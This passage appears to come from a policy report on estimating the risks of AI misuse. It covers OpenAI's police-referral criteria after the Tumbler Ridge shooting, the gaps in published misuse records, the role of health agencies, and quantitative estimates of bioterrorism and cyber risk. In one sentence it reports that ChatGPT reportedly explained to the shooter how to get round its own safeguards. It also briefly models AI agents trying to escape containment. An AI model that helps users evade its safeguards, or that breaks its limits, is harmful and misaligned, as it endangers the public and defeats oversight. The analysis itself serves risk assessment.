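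OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it for breaking the rules on violence but did not find "credible and imminent planning". The company told 1130 NewsRadio that its standard for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

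According to The Decoder, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police. Staff disagreed, and management decided against it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, only after the shooter's name became public.

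O'Leary says that OpenAI would now refer the first account under its revised criteria, which allow for a user who poses a danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had started revising the criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting, but O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts already closed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still requires "an imminent and credible risk". The company therefore kept its formal standard but now needs less evidence to meet it.

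The later shooting does not show how strong the evidence of danger was in June 2025. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes another case that staff debated, in which a Texas teenager role-played an attack on his school and uploaded a picture of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him either, and employees know of no violence by him since. It did report a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

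British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that the claims are untested and that the case centres on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. In the same month, a journalist published some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot reportedly explained how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

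OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 people a year, according to Mint. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it referred more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which would be roughly 27 to 53 times the old rate. The company gave no breakdown, so nobody outside it can tell how many of those people were dangerous.

### Why most alarms are false

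Very few users are planning an attack, so even an extremely accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 1.2 billion users and 100 of them are really plotting violence. Its detector catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 other users. It then produces

100 × 0.9 = 90 true alarms, and 1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 false ones.

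Only 90 of the 12,090 alarms, or about 0.7%, are real. If the company sent them all to the police, officers would investigate about 133 innocent people for every plotter.

Human reviewers can improve on this because they read the surrounding conversation. Suppose they keep 80% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. Suppose also that half of the remaining plotters and 5% of the remaining innocent users then meet the company's strict standard for referral.

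| Stage | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share that is real | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | 90 | 12,000 | 0.7% | 10 |
| After human review | 72 | 240 | 23% | 28 |
| After a strict referral standard | 36 | 12 | 75% | 64 |

Each screening stage makes the remaining alarms more reliable but also drops some real plotters. If the company dropped the strict standard and referred everyone left after human review, it would report twice as many plotters to the police, but also 20 times as many innocent people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra plotters would do and what happens to the innocent people.

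Reports of child abuse material are far more numerous than referrals for planned violence. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. Possessing such an image is already a crime, and software can match many images against known ones, whereas a referral for planned violence involves predicting what somebody will do.

### The objections and the replies

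OpenAI's legal team argued for more privacy, and the company noted that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to lower, mandatory reporting standards. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares chatbot conversations to emails, which few people would want Google to monitor and report. The sociologist Mike Zajko adds that AI companies already hold a lot of sensitive information, and that compulsory sharing with the police would worsen existing privacy concerns. People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts might also stop talking about them.

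Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that internal review is not enough when public safety is at stake. A practical reply to Geist is also that OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read the ones its systems flag, so users have lost that part of their privacy whether or not anyone calls the police. Banning an account may achieve little on its own, since the Tumbler Ridge shooter used another one.

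But a referral can harm an innocent person in ways that a ban cannot, such as by bringing armed officers to the door. The objections are therefore strong against requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation, and weaker against referring the few cases that still worry trained reviewers. The harm also depends on what the police do first. If a specialist quietly checks whether the person has a record of threats or access to weapons, that does less damage than an unannounced visit and draws on information the company lacks. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with Canadian police, which would make such checks easier.

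### What the records leave out

Misuse reports cover only people who were caught on monitored services. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of accounts used for such activity would be about 1,040 if Anthropic's monitoring catches 80% of them, but about 10,400 if it catches 8%. The count alone does not show which total is closer.

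The people who are caught are also unlikely to be typical of those who misuse AI. Anthropic says that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, while skilled users make their work look innocent. Some customers, including the platform for virologists, use a service that lets them talk to the model without the company keeping a record of their conversations.

Developers have no record of how people use downloadable models. A researcher in China whom Anthropic banned was already using a self-hosted model alongside Claude to build military targeting software. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. As downloadable models improve, company reports will probably cover a smaller share of serious misuse, and a fall in reported cases could mean only that attackers had moved elsewhere.

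Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when the report came out. A dramatic case can advertise a model's power and its maker's vigilance, and a company may choose not to publish an embarrassing one. For example, Canadians learned of OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account from a newspaper.

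Regular reports with fixed categories would leave companies less room to choose what to report. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that OpenAI plans to publish the first of its half-yearly safety reports in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples. Developers would help more by measuring what their monitoring misses. Testers could open 100 accounts that imitate attackers and count how many the company catches. Real attackers may be harder to catch than testers, but even a rough detection rate would make a figure like 832 easier to interpret.

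### Why few known cases prove little about rare disasters

Known cases provide the least evidence about the most severe harms, because such harms would be rare even if the risk were unacceptably high. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is either 2% or 0.02% a year. The chance of three years without an attack would be 94% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower. Three such years are therefore weak evidence for the lower rate, favouring it by only about 1.06 to 1 even though the rates differ by a factor of 100. They are even weaker evidence about the newest models, which did not exist for most of that time.

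Failed attempts are more informative, because many can occur before one succeeds. A count of people harmed by AI would leave out the Yemeni rocket, but the case shows that a group with weapons and a reason to use them worked with a leading model long enough to reach a field test, and that the developer did not stop the group before then.

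## What public health contributes

Police and intelligence agencies have very few attempted mass killings to learn from, but health agencies can learn from every natural epidemic. A virus fills hospital beds in much the same way whether it came from an animal or a terrorist's laboratory, although a terrorist could release it in several cities at once. Health agencies can therefore estimate how many people a biological or chemical event would harm, and how far detection, treatment, vaccines and hospital capacity would reduce that number. No test of an AI model measures either of these.

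The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Health agencies know little about the threat, but they are the main source of information on its consequences. They also know how vulnerable a country is, because they run much of its defence.

### How earlier detection changes the number of cases

Suppose that an attacker infects 10 people with a contagious virus, and that each of them infects 3 others two weeks later. The infections then come in waves of 10, 30, 90, 270 and so on. Once doctors recognise the outbreak, isolation, treatment and vaccination reduce the number that each patient infects from 3 to 0.5. The later waves are then half, a quarter and an eighth of the last big wave, and together they add up to one more wave of the same size. (All the inputs in this example are illustrative.)

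| Controls start | Size of the last big wave | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 90 | 10 + 30 + 90 + 90 = 220 |
| Week 6 | 270 | 670 |
| Week 8 | 810 | 2,020 |
| Week 10 | 2,430 | 6,070 |

Each two-week delay roughly triples the total. Deaths can rise even faster, because hospitals fill up. If a city has 300 suitable beds, and the disease kills 10% of patients who get one and 30% of those who do not, a wave of 90 patients leads to 9 deaths. A wave of 810 leads to 183 deaths, 30 among the 300 patients with beds and 153 among the 510 without. That is about 20 times as many deaths from 9 times as many patients.

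How dangerous an AI model is depends partly on how soon controls start. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year and controls would start in week 8, the expected harm is about 20 cases a year. A model that doubled the chance of an attack would raise the expected harm to 40. A budget cut that delayed controls to week 10 would raise it from 20 to 61, even without the model. If the health agency started controls in week 6, the expected harm would be about 13 cases a year, even with the model in use.

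Detection can stop an outbreak only if doctors can then respond effectively. If the available measures cut the number of people each patient infects from 3 to 1.5, the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. Isolating patients would also fail to prevent much of the transmission of a virus that spreads before people feel ill.

For diseases that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, delay adds cases instead of multiplying them. Suppose 1,000 people inhale enough anthrax to make them ill, 100 of them fall ill each day starting on day 3, and antibiotics protect everyone who is still well. Then 200 people fall ill if the antibiotics arrive at the end of day 4, and 500 if they arrive three days later.

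A nerve agent can kill within minutes, so the harm depends on whether ambulances carry the antidote and hospitals can cope with the number of people who arrive. After the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, more than 5,000 people sought medical care, most with mild symptoms or none.

AI may make early detection of outbreaks more important. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* relays a warning from NIST that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that would get past the tools companies currently use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If screening fails, an attack may go undetected until someone gets sick.

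### Project BioShield and who decides what

US law already divides one kind of threat judgement between a security department and a health department. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 created a way for the government to buy drugs and vaccines that have few other customers, such as treatments for anthrax. *The Public Health and Welfare*, Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets out the decisions:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents present a "material threat" to the population, serious enough to affect national security. The Secretary consults the health department and uses all relevant intelligence, however secret.
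2. The Secretary of Health and Human Services assesses what exposure to those agents would do to public health, and decides for which of them the country needs countermeasures (drugs, vaccines or devices).
3. The health department, in consultation with homeland security, checks whether suitable countermeasures exist. It publishes the results, except for details that would reveal weaknesses.
4. If no suitable product is available, the two secretaries can jointly ask the President to approve a call for one, with a commitment to buy it. Their proposal estimates the number of doses and the price.
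5. The health department chooses what to buy for the national stockpile. It has to consider how much the country needs, whether manufacturers can deliver within ten years and whether the product lacks a commercial market.
6. The health department tells committees of Congress about each decision to spend the money, and negotiates the contracts.

Every March the two departments also send Congress all current threat determinations. The Pink Sheet's *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats* reports that the first ones covered anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiological or nuclear devices, and that no purchase can begin without a determination.

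The first two decisions need different evidence. An intelligence report that a state has worked on a toxin is little help in estimating how many people the toxin would poison or whether an existing drug would save them. A doctor can estimate both without knowing which state is involved. The health department can therefore find that an agent needs no new countermeasure without disputing the intelligence.

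Clear roles did not make the programme fast or simple. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007) found that Congress gave the money, originally $5.6 billion over ten years, to homeland security, while the health department signed the contracts. The process the agencies used to decide what to buy had already changed several times. Seven years after the Act, *National Preparedness* (2011), from Congress's audit office, GAO, still reported that few countermeasures were available. BioShield is a good example of how to divide up questions, but its process is slow for AI, where a new model may arrive every few weeks.

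### Select agents: ranking pathogens and checking people

The US select agent rules control who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The health department lists those that threaten people, and the agriculture department lists those that threaten animals and plants. When deciding what to list, health officials consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. Agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse are classed as Tier 1, and laboratories that hold them need stricter security.

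A laboratory has to register before it can hold a listed agent, and the FBI must check everyone who will have access. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records for legal grounds to exclude the person, such as a serious conviction. The department that runs the registration then grants or refuses access. This arrangement leaves ranking viruses to virologists and investigating people to the FBI.

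These checks look for a past record, so they don't detect someone who has no record but is planning an attack. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, came from a US Army biodefence scientist with authorised access to anthrax. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found the scientific evidence against him weaker than the FBI had claimed. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trained insider who would have passed a check on credentials.

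AI developers that offer stronger biology models to approved users must decide which abilities are dangerous and which customers to trust, but they cannot search government records as the FBI does.

### The smallpox vaccination programme of 2002–2003

In December 2002 the US government asked health workers who would respond to a smallpox attack to volunteer for vaccination, based on a threat judgement they could not examine. The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two approved laboratories, one American and one Russian, still held the virus. President Bush said that hostile regimes might also have it, but that the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

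*Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*, by the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser on health policy, describes how little else people learned about the intelligence. Newspapers quoted unnamed officials who said that Iraq had the virus, and other reports named North Korea, Russia and France. Many health workers suspected a link with the coming war. The secret National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which the government later declassified in part, put the chances that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme at "even". American inspectors later found no direct evidence that Iraq had kept the virus.

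The number of planned vaccinations grew much faster than the published reasons for them. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating only the teams that would handle the first cases, and their chairman, John Modlin, suggested up to 20,000 people. In July the New York Times reported a government plan for half a million. In October the advisers raised their own target to 500,000, reasoning that patients would go to the nearest hospital and that about 5,100 hospitals might each vaccinate about 100 staff. Modlin called this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. The final policy covered as many as 10 million responders and then any member of the public who insisted.

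Civilian smallpox vaccination began on 24 January 2003. By 28 March, 29,584 people had received the vaccine, or about 3,300 a week, according to *Adverse Events Following Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The CDC's *Adverse Events Following Civilian Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) put the total at 34,541 a month later, so the pace had dropped to about 1,200 a week. By the end of October, the total was 37,901, which was 7.6% of the first target and 0.4% of the second.

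*Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003* (2005) counted 822 reports of adverse events among the people vaccinated. One hundred were serious, about one for every 380 people vaccinated. The serious reports included 85 hospital stays and 3 deaths. Doctors had not expected the 21 cases of inflammation in or around the heart or the 10 cases of reduced blood flow to the heart.

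A report of illness after vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) found no rise in cardiac deaths after the city vaccinated more than 6 million people. So many New Yorkers came forward because there was smallpox in the city. In 2003, volunteers could see figures only for the risks of the vaccine, not for the risk of smallpox.

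Whether vaccination was worth the risk depended on a number that nobody gave them. Suppose that the vaccine did cause all 3 deaths, a risk of about 1 in 12,600. Suppose too that smallpox kills 30% of unvaccinated patients, that the vaccine gives full protection, and that an attack would infect 1% of unvaccinated responders. Vaccination then lowers a responder's own risk of death only if the chance of an attack is above

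(3 ÷ 37,901) ÷ (0.30 × 0.01) ≈ 2.6%.

A nurse who thought the chance was 10% should have accepted vaccination, and one who thought it was 0.1% had good reason to refuse. The 1% is invented, and the calculation leaves out the protection that a vaccinated team would give everyone else. The government told its advisers only that the risk was "low but not zero". Modlin said they could not put a number on it.

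The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) found that the government never fully explained the public health reasons for the policy, and that this contributed to the poor turnout. In the chapter *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the committee wrote that something had "severely constrained" the CDC's ability to speak with authority, and presumed that the constraint came from the top of the executive branch. The secrecy also alarmed some people. The head of one large hospital system told the committee of a fear that somebody had made a smallpox weapon and that the government was hiding it.

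In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local health agencies said that the smallpox programme had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism, and some agencies delayed childhood vaccinations. The programme also led to new partnerships between hospitals and health departments, which a Minnesota health official told CIDRAP News were its most valuable result (CIDRAP, *IOM says poor communication hurt CDC smallpox efforts*).

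The committee did not judge whether the policy was right. Better communication might have led to even fewer vaccinations. If the government had said that there was an even chance that Iraq had the virus, and no sign that it planned to use it, many nurses would reasonably have declined the vaccine, but their decision would have been better informed.

A health body in this position needs a range for the probability, the analysts' confidence in it, and the period it covers, but not the names of informants. A few health officials with security clearances should also read the full evidence and say publicly whether the summary is fair. If the government refuses both, the health body can still decide in advance what would make it act. One university health system did this in 2002, when it planned to vaccinate against smallpox only if a case occurred anywhere in the world, if federal or state officials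 gave information about a serious risk, or if somebody found the virus outside the two approved laboratories.

### Health agencies and AI by late 2026

Health agencies had only a small visible part in judging threats from AI by late 2026. In the United States, the clearest sign of their involvement is a place on TRAINS, a taskforce that examines national security risks from AI. The government's AI testing centre, called CAISI in May 2026, runs the taskforce, which had more than ten member agencies by then. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, says these reportedly include the National Institutes of Health, which mainly funds and conducts medical research. A different agency, the CDC, is responsible for finding and stopping outbreaks.

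The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan puts the testing centre in charge of biological evaluations, together with other agencies with relevant expertise, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The CDC has an AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, but ExecutiveGov's summary shows that its four pillars concern the CDC's own use of AI, its data and its staff.

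The testing centre has had its own biologists. Steph Guerra, who has a doctorate in cancer research, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models at NIST. But a biologist who tests models may not know how many days a state laboratory needs to confirm an unusual infection.

There are also fewer people who might be able to judge the threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the government's biodefence staff had been cut and that a revised policy for screening orders of genetic material was a year overdue. A former outbreak-policy expert told the paper that officials had "kneecapped themselves".

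In Britain, the government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The UK Health Security Agency's role is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic could together contribute twice as much as the government, and the lab may have to judge their models, which is another reason to involve a health agency.

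The WHO has published guidance on dangerous life-science research and on the use of large AI models in health care. It has no publicly known role in judging whether a particular model makes an attack more likely or more harmful. It depends on governments to report outbreaks and share data, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

### What the National Academies and SecureBio recommend

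The US National Academies reviewed AI and biological risk in 2025. According to *AI's Next Security Problem May Be Biological*, an article on the partisan site Conservative Free Press, the review found that no AI tool could then design a completely new virus, and that misuse would most likely cause local harm, not a global disaster. The review recommended watching for models that can predict how infectious a pathogen is or design a virus from scratch.

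Part of that finding is already out of date, because AI models have since designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses do not make people ill, so the estimate of local harm may still hold. Somebody has to decide whether it does, and a health agency would be an obvious choice.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) argues that governments should prepare before a model reaches dangerous biological ability. The organisation credits Anthropic with giving selected companies and agencies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but says that US officials improvised two months later, when the company released its Fable model to the public. SecureBio makes three proposals:

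- Independent evaluators should get proper access to new models. The government would require biological tests for any model that it buys or uses, and developers that submit to testing and fix the problems would get some protection from lawsuits.
- Technical bodies should standardise the tests, so that a score means the same thing for every model. One example is BioTIER, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, even disguised ones, while still answering harmless questions about biology.
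- Advanced biological abilities should be closed by default to users whose identity nobody has verified, under one national standard instead of each company's own rules.

These proposals are sensible, but they would improve information about models and users, not about consequences. SecureBio assigns no task to a health agency and does not say who should have the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. It also combines several tests into a single Bio Capabilities Index, but a health department could not decide from a rise in that index whether to order more vaccine.

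In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi, a doctor, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. A set of proposals on The Republic of Agora (2026) would give the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a unit for biological threats and put the CDC in charge of combining outbreak data from across the government. With both in place, a trigger could depend on the state of the country's defences as well as on an AI model's score.

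Involving the CDC need not slow every model release, because the consequences of releasing a known pathogen do not change when a new model comes out. The CDC could estimate those consequences once, for perhaps a dozen scenarios, and give a table of the estimates to whoever judges the models. It would have to revise an estimate only if a model might help to create something worse than the known pathogen, or if the defences changed, for example because of a new vaccine or a cut in the staff who watch for outbreaks.

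## Combining the evidence into an estimate of risk

A health agency's estimate of how many people an outbreak would kill is one of the numbers in a risk estimate. A risk analyst also has to know how many people could start such an outbreak, how many of them would try, and how often an attempt would succeed. The expected harm is the product of all four:

expected harm a year = N × T × S × D

- N is the number of people or groups who could carry out the attack, given their skills, money and equipment. Scientists can estimate it, partly from uplift trials.
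- T is the average number of attempts that each of them makes in a year. For very rare attacks it is a tiny fraction, the share who try. Intelligence agencies and police know most about it.
- S is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It depends on the limiting step and on the defences, so the analyst needs scientists, network defenders and investigators.
- D is the harm from one successful attack, such as the number of deaths. For biological and chemical attacks, health agencies can supply it.

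An AI model can change any of these. To find out what it adds, the analyst does the calculation twice, once for a world in which attackers have only the tools they would otherwise have (marked 0) and once for a world in which they also have the model (marked 1):

added harm a year = (N₁ × T₁ × S₁ × D₁) − (N₀ × T₀ × S₀ × D₀)

Modest changes in the four factors compound. If a model raises each factor by half, the harm is about five times as great (1.5⁴ ≈ 5), but a developer who measured only the chance of success would find a rise of 50%.

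The formula also works for control incidents. Here, N is the number of times a developer runs an AI agent in a year, T is the share of runs in which the agent tries to get past its limits, and S is the chance that containment fails.

### The GovAI estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti (2025) did this calculation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He asked what would follow if a trial found that a model enabled 10 more in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the same scenario, a second study finds that such graduates can use the model to write an attack plan that expert judges rate 7 out of 9.

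The attackers are "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. Here, an epidemic means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, and it assumes that nobody adds new safeguards.

Righetti breaks N down into the number of people with enough money, the share of them who could make the virus, and the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. The table shows his inputs, with an arrow where the model changes one, and gives their product in the last row.

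| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

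Without the model, the three groups together carry out 0.0079 attacks a year, or one every 126 years. With it, they carry out 0.056, or one every 18 years. Righetti assumes that one attack in five causes an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His own figures, from a simulation that allows for uncertainty in every input, are 0.15% and 1.05%.

The third row has no arrows, although the scenario includes help with planning. Righetti reasons that people who could make a virus only with the model's help would be less able than those who can already make one, and that the help with planning roughly makes up for this.

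The summary on GovAI's website gives lower probabilities than the full report. In the summary, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, which it equates with about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion in damages. The full report gives 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, because the 90% interval for the probability with the model runs from 0.15% to 13%.

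Dividing the deaths by the probability shows how severe an epidemic each version assumes. If the summary's 10,000 deaths are the increase, an epidemic kills 10,000 ÷ 0.005 = 2 million people. If they are the total, it kills about 1.7 million. The full report's figures give 12,000 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 1.3 million, but the report's stated input is 2.5 million.

The mismatch arises because the report's "expected deaths" are medians of simulated results. Expected harm is a mean, and a few simulated results with enormous death tolls pull the mean far above the median. If the results are roughly log-normal, as products of many uncertain factors tend to be, the mean is about four times the median. The model would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000, and anyone who weighed the 12,000 against the cost of a safeguard would undervalue it.

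### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of the number of people rests on good data. US universities award about 2,600 doctorates a year in laboratory biology. Righetti multiplies this by 16 year-groups, by the 60% who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world, which gives about 87,000. He rounds this up to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

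He relied largely on experts to estimate the chance of laboratory success, because he knew of no published trial. Somebody who keeps trying for a year is more likely to succeed than somebody who gives up after a month, but he assumed, based on past terrorist plots and a survey, that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Only 8% of those who last a month would then still be working after a year. He checked this assumption against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. A model that helps only the most persistent attackers therefore adds little to the risk. The later Boston trial suggests that mid-2025 models would be unlikely to produce the scenario's 10-point gain, although the trial was shorter and used different tasks.

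The estimate of practical success relies more on historical cases. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals who wanted biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. Righetti also uses plots against US presidents and elaborate heists as rough outer limits. Since the Second World War, 2 of 32 such plots at least injured the president, while 18 of 23 heists worked. His final figure for STEM graduates is 26% in the main tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% for graduates and others would raise the final probability with the model from 1.1% to about 2%.

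The estimated one-in-five chance that an attack causes an epidemic is the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that some known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, rounded up to 20%. Some of the reasoning is withheld because it could help an attacker, so most readers cannot check it. The estimate of severity is based on the long record of natural epidemics.

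The weakest input is the share of people who try. Case studies suggest that over 30 years, perhaps two people with STEM degrees might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which he converts to about 0.01 per million people a year. The rate of plots against US presidents would give 0.1. Some of the experts he surveyed gave figures as high as 100, which he thought unreasonable. Public records may also miss most of the people who intend an attack. They show about one ricin case in the United States every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin.

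### Which input matters most

Halving and doubling two of the inputs changes the result as follows. The figures are the increase in the annual probability of an epidemic, in percentage points.

| Input | Halved | As estimated | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM graduates who could make the virus with the model (11%) | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.66 |
| Share of capable people who try, in all groups | 0.48 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

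The share who try matters more because it applies to every group, and it is also the more uncertain of the two. For PhDs and STEM graduates, Righetti's range runs from a tenth of his estimate to ten times it. If the estimates for all three groups were off by that much, the increase would be anywhere from about 0.1 to 10 points. No test of an AI model can narrow that range, but an intelligence agency or the FBI might. Expected deaths are also proportional to severity, and its range, from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, is just as wide.

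Only about a third of the increase follows from the trial result. If the STEM graduates' success rate rose from 1% to 11% and nothing else changed, the probability of an epidemic would reach 0.47%. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that the model would also help the other groups and that more people would try once they had a better chance of success. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the trial would provide little evidence for the first and none for the second.

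### Asking experts for numbers

When records are this thin, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for estimates. Each expert gets a precisely worded question and answers with a range, usually a low value, a best guess and a high value. In a Delphi study, the experts then see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Analysts combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each input's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times.

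Righetti drew on a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed a draft of his report. They gave ranges for every input, saw what those ranges implied, and could overrule the result if it looked wrong. Their median probability of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without the model and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

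The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers and reasoning before they gave their own, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Righetti acknowledges that reviewers who know the argument can find its faults but may also drift towards its conclusions. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

A median can also misrepresent a divided group. In the larger survey, answers on whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic exists clustered near certainty and well below it, so few people held the median view. Some participants had also apparently misread the question. Righetti sensibly gave the survey little weight on this point, but the input therefore reflects his own judgement more than the participants'.

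Analysts can test how far to trust a panel by asking it some questions that an experiment will soon answer. The panel that overestimated the Boston novices would have been a good candidate for this test. Anyone who consulted its members again could reasonably lower the members' estimates of what novices achieve.

### A model of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Cyber attacks happen often enough for analysts to start from records of real ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. It uses four factors to estimate the expected economic damage per year: the number of attackers (N), the attempts each makes in a year (T), the chance of success (S) and the damage from a success (D).

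The researchers first estimated the damage that attackers would do with little or no AI, using threat intelligence and past cases. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Then they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. When a better model appears, an analyst can use these answers to convert its test score into a risk estimate without assembling the experts again.

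Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the numbers for one scenario in a two-round Delphi study. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The leading AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. A model that could reliably do every task in both tests would raise it much further. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. All four factors contributed to the increase in estimated risk.

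The simulated experts' estimates are the doubtful part of the method. They closely matched the human experts' probabilities, but were often much lower for how far AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They were also given with more confidence, which was least justified for these three quantities because the human experts disagreed most about them. If the human experts are right, the other scenarios understate the risk.

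Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Comparisons within their model may be more reliable. In the model, AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. A hospital could use that comparison to decide where to strengthen its defences, even if the dollar figures are wrong.

The risk estimate also has a ceiling because it is based on test scores. Once models solve every task in the two tests, the estimate cannot rise any further, even if the models keep improving.

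### Attackers who adapt

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for equipment such as nuclear reactors, not for adversaries who can choose the worst moment to attack. The US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorists in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in January 2006. It then asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the assessment.

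The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that starts with an attack and branches at each later choice or event, such as which agent the attackers use and whether anyone detects them. Experts supplied the probability of each branch, according to an appendix to the National Academies' review. Each path through the tree led to an estimate of the consequences.

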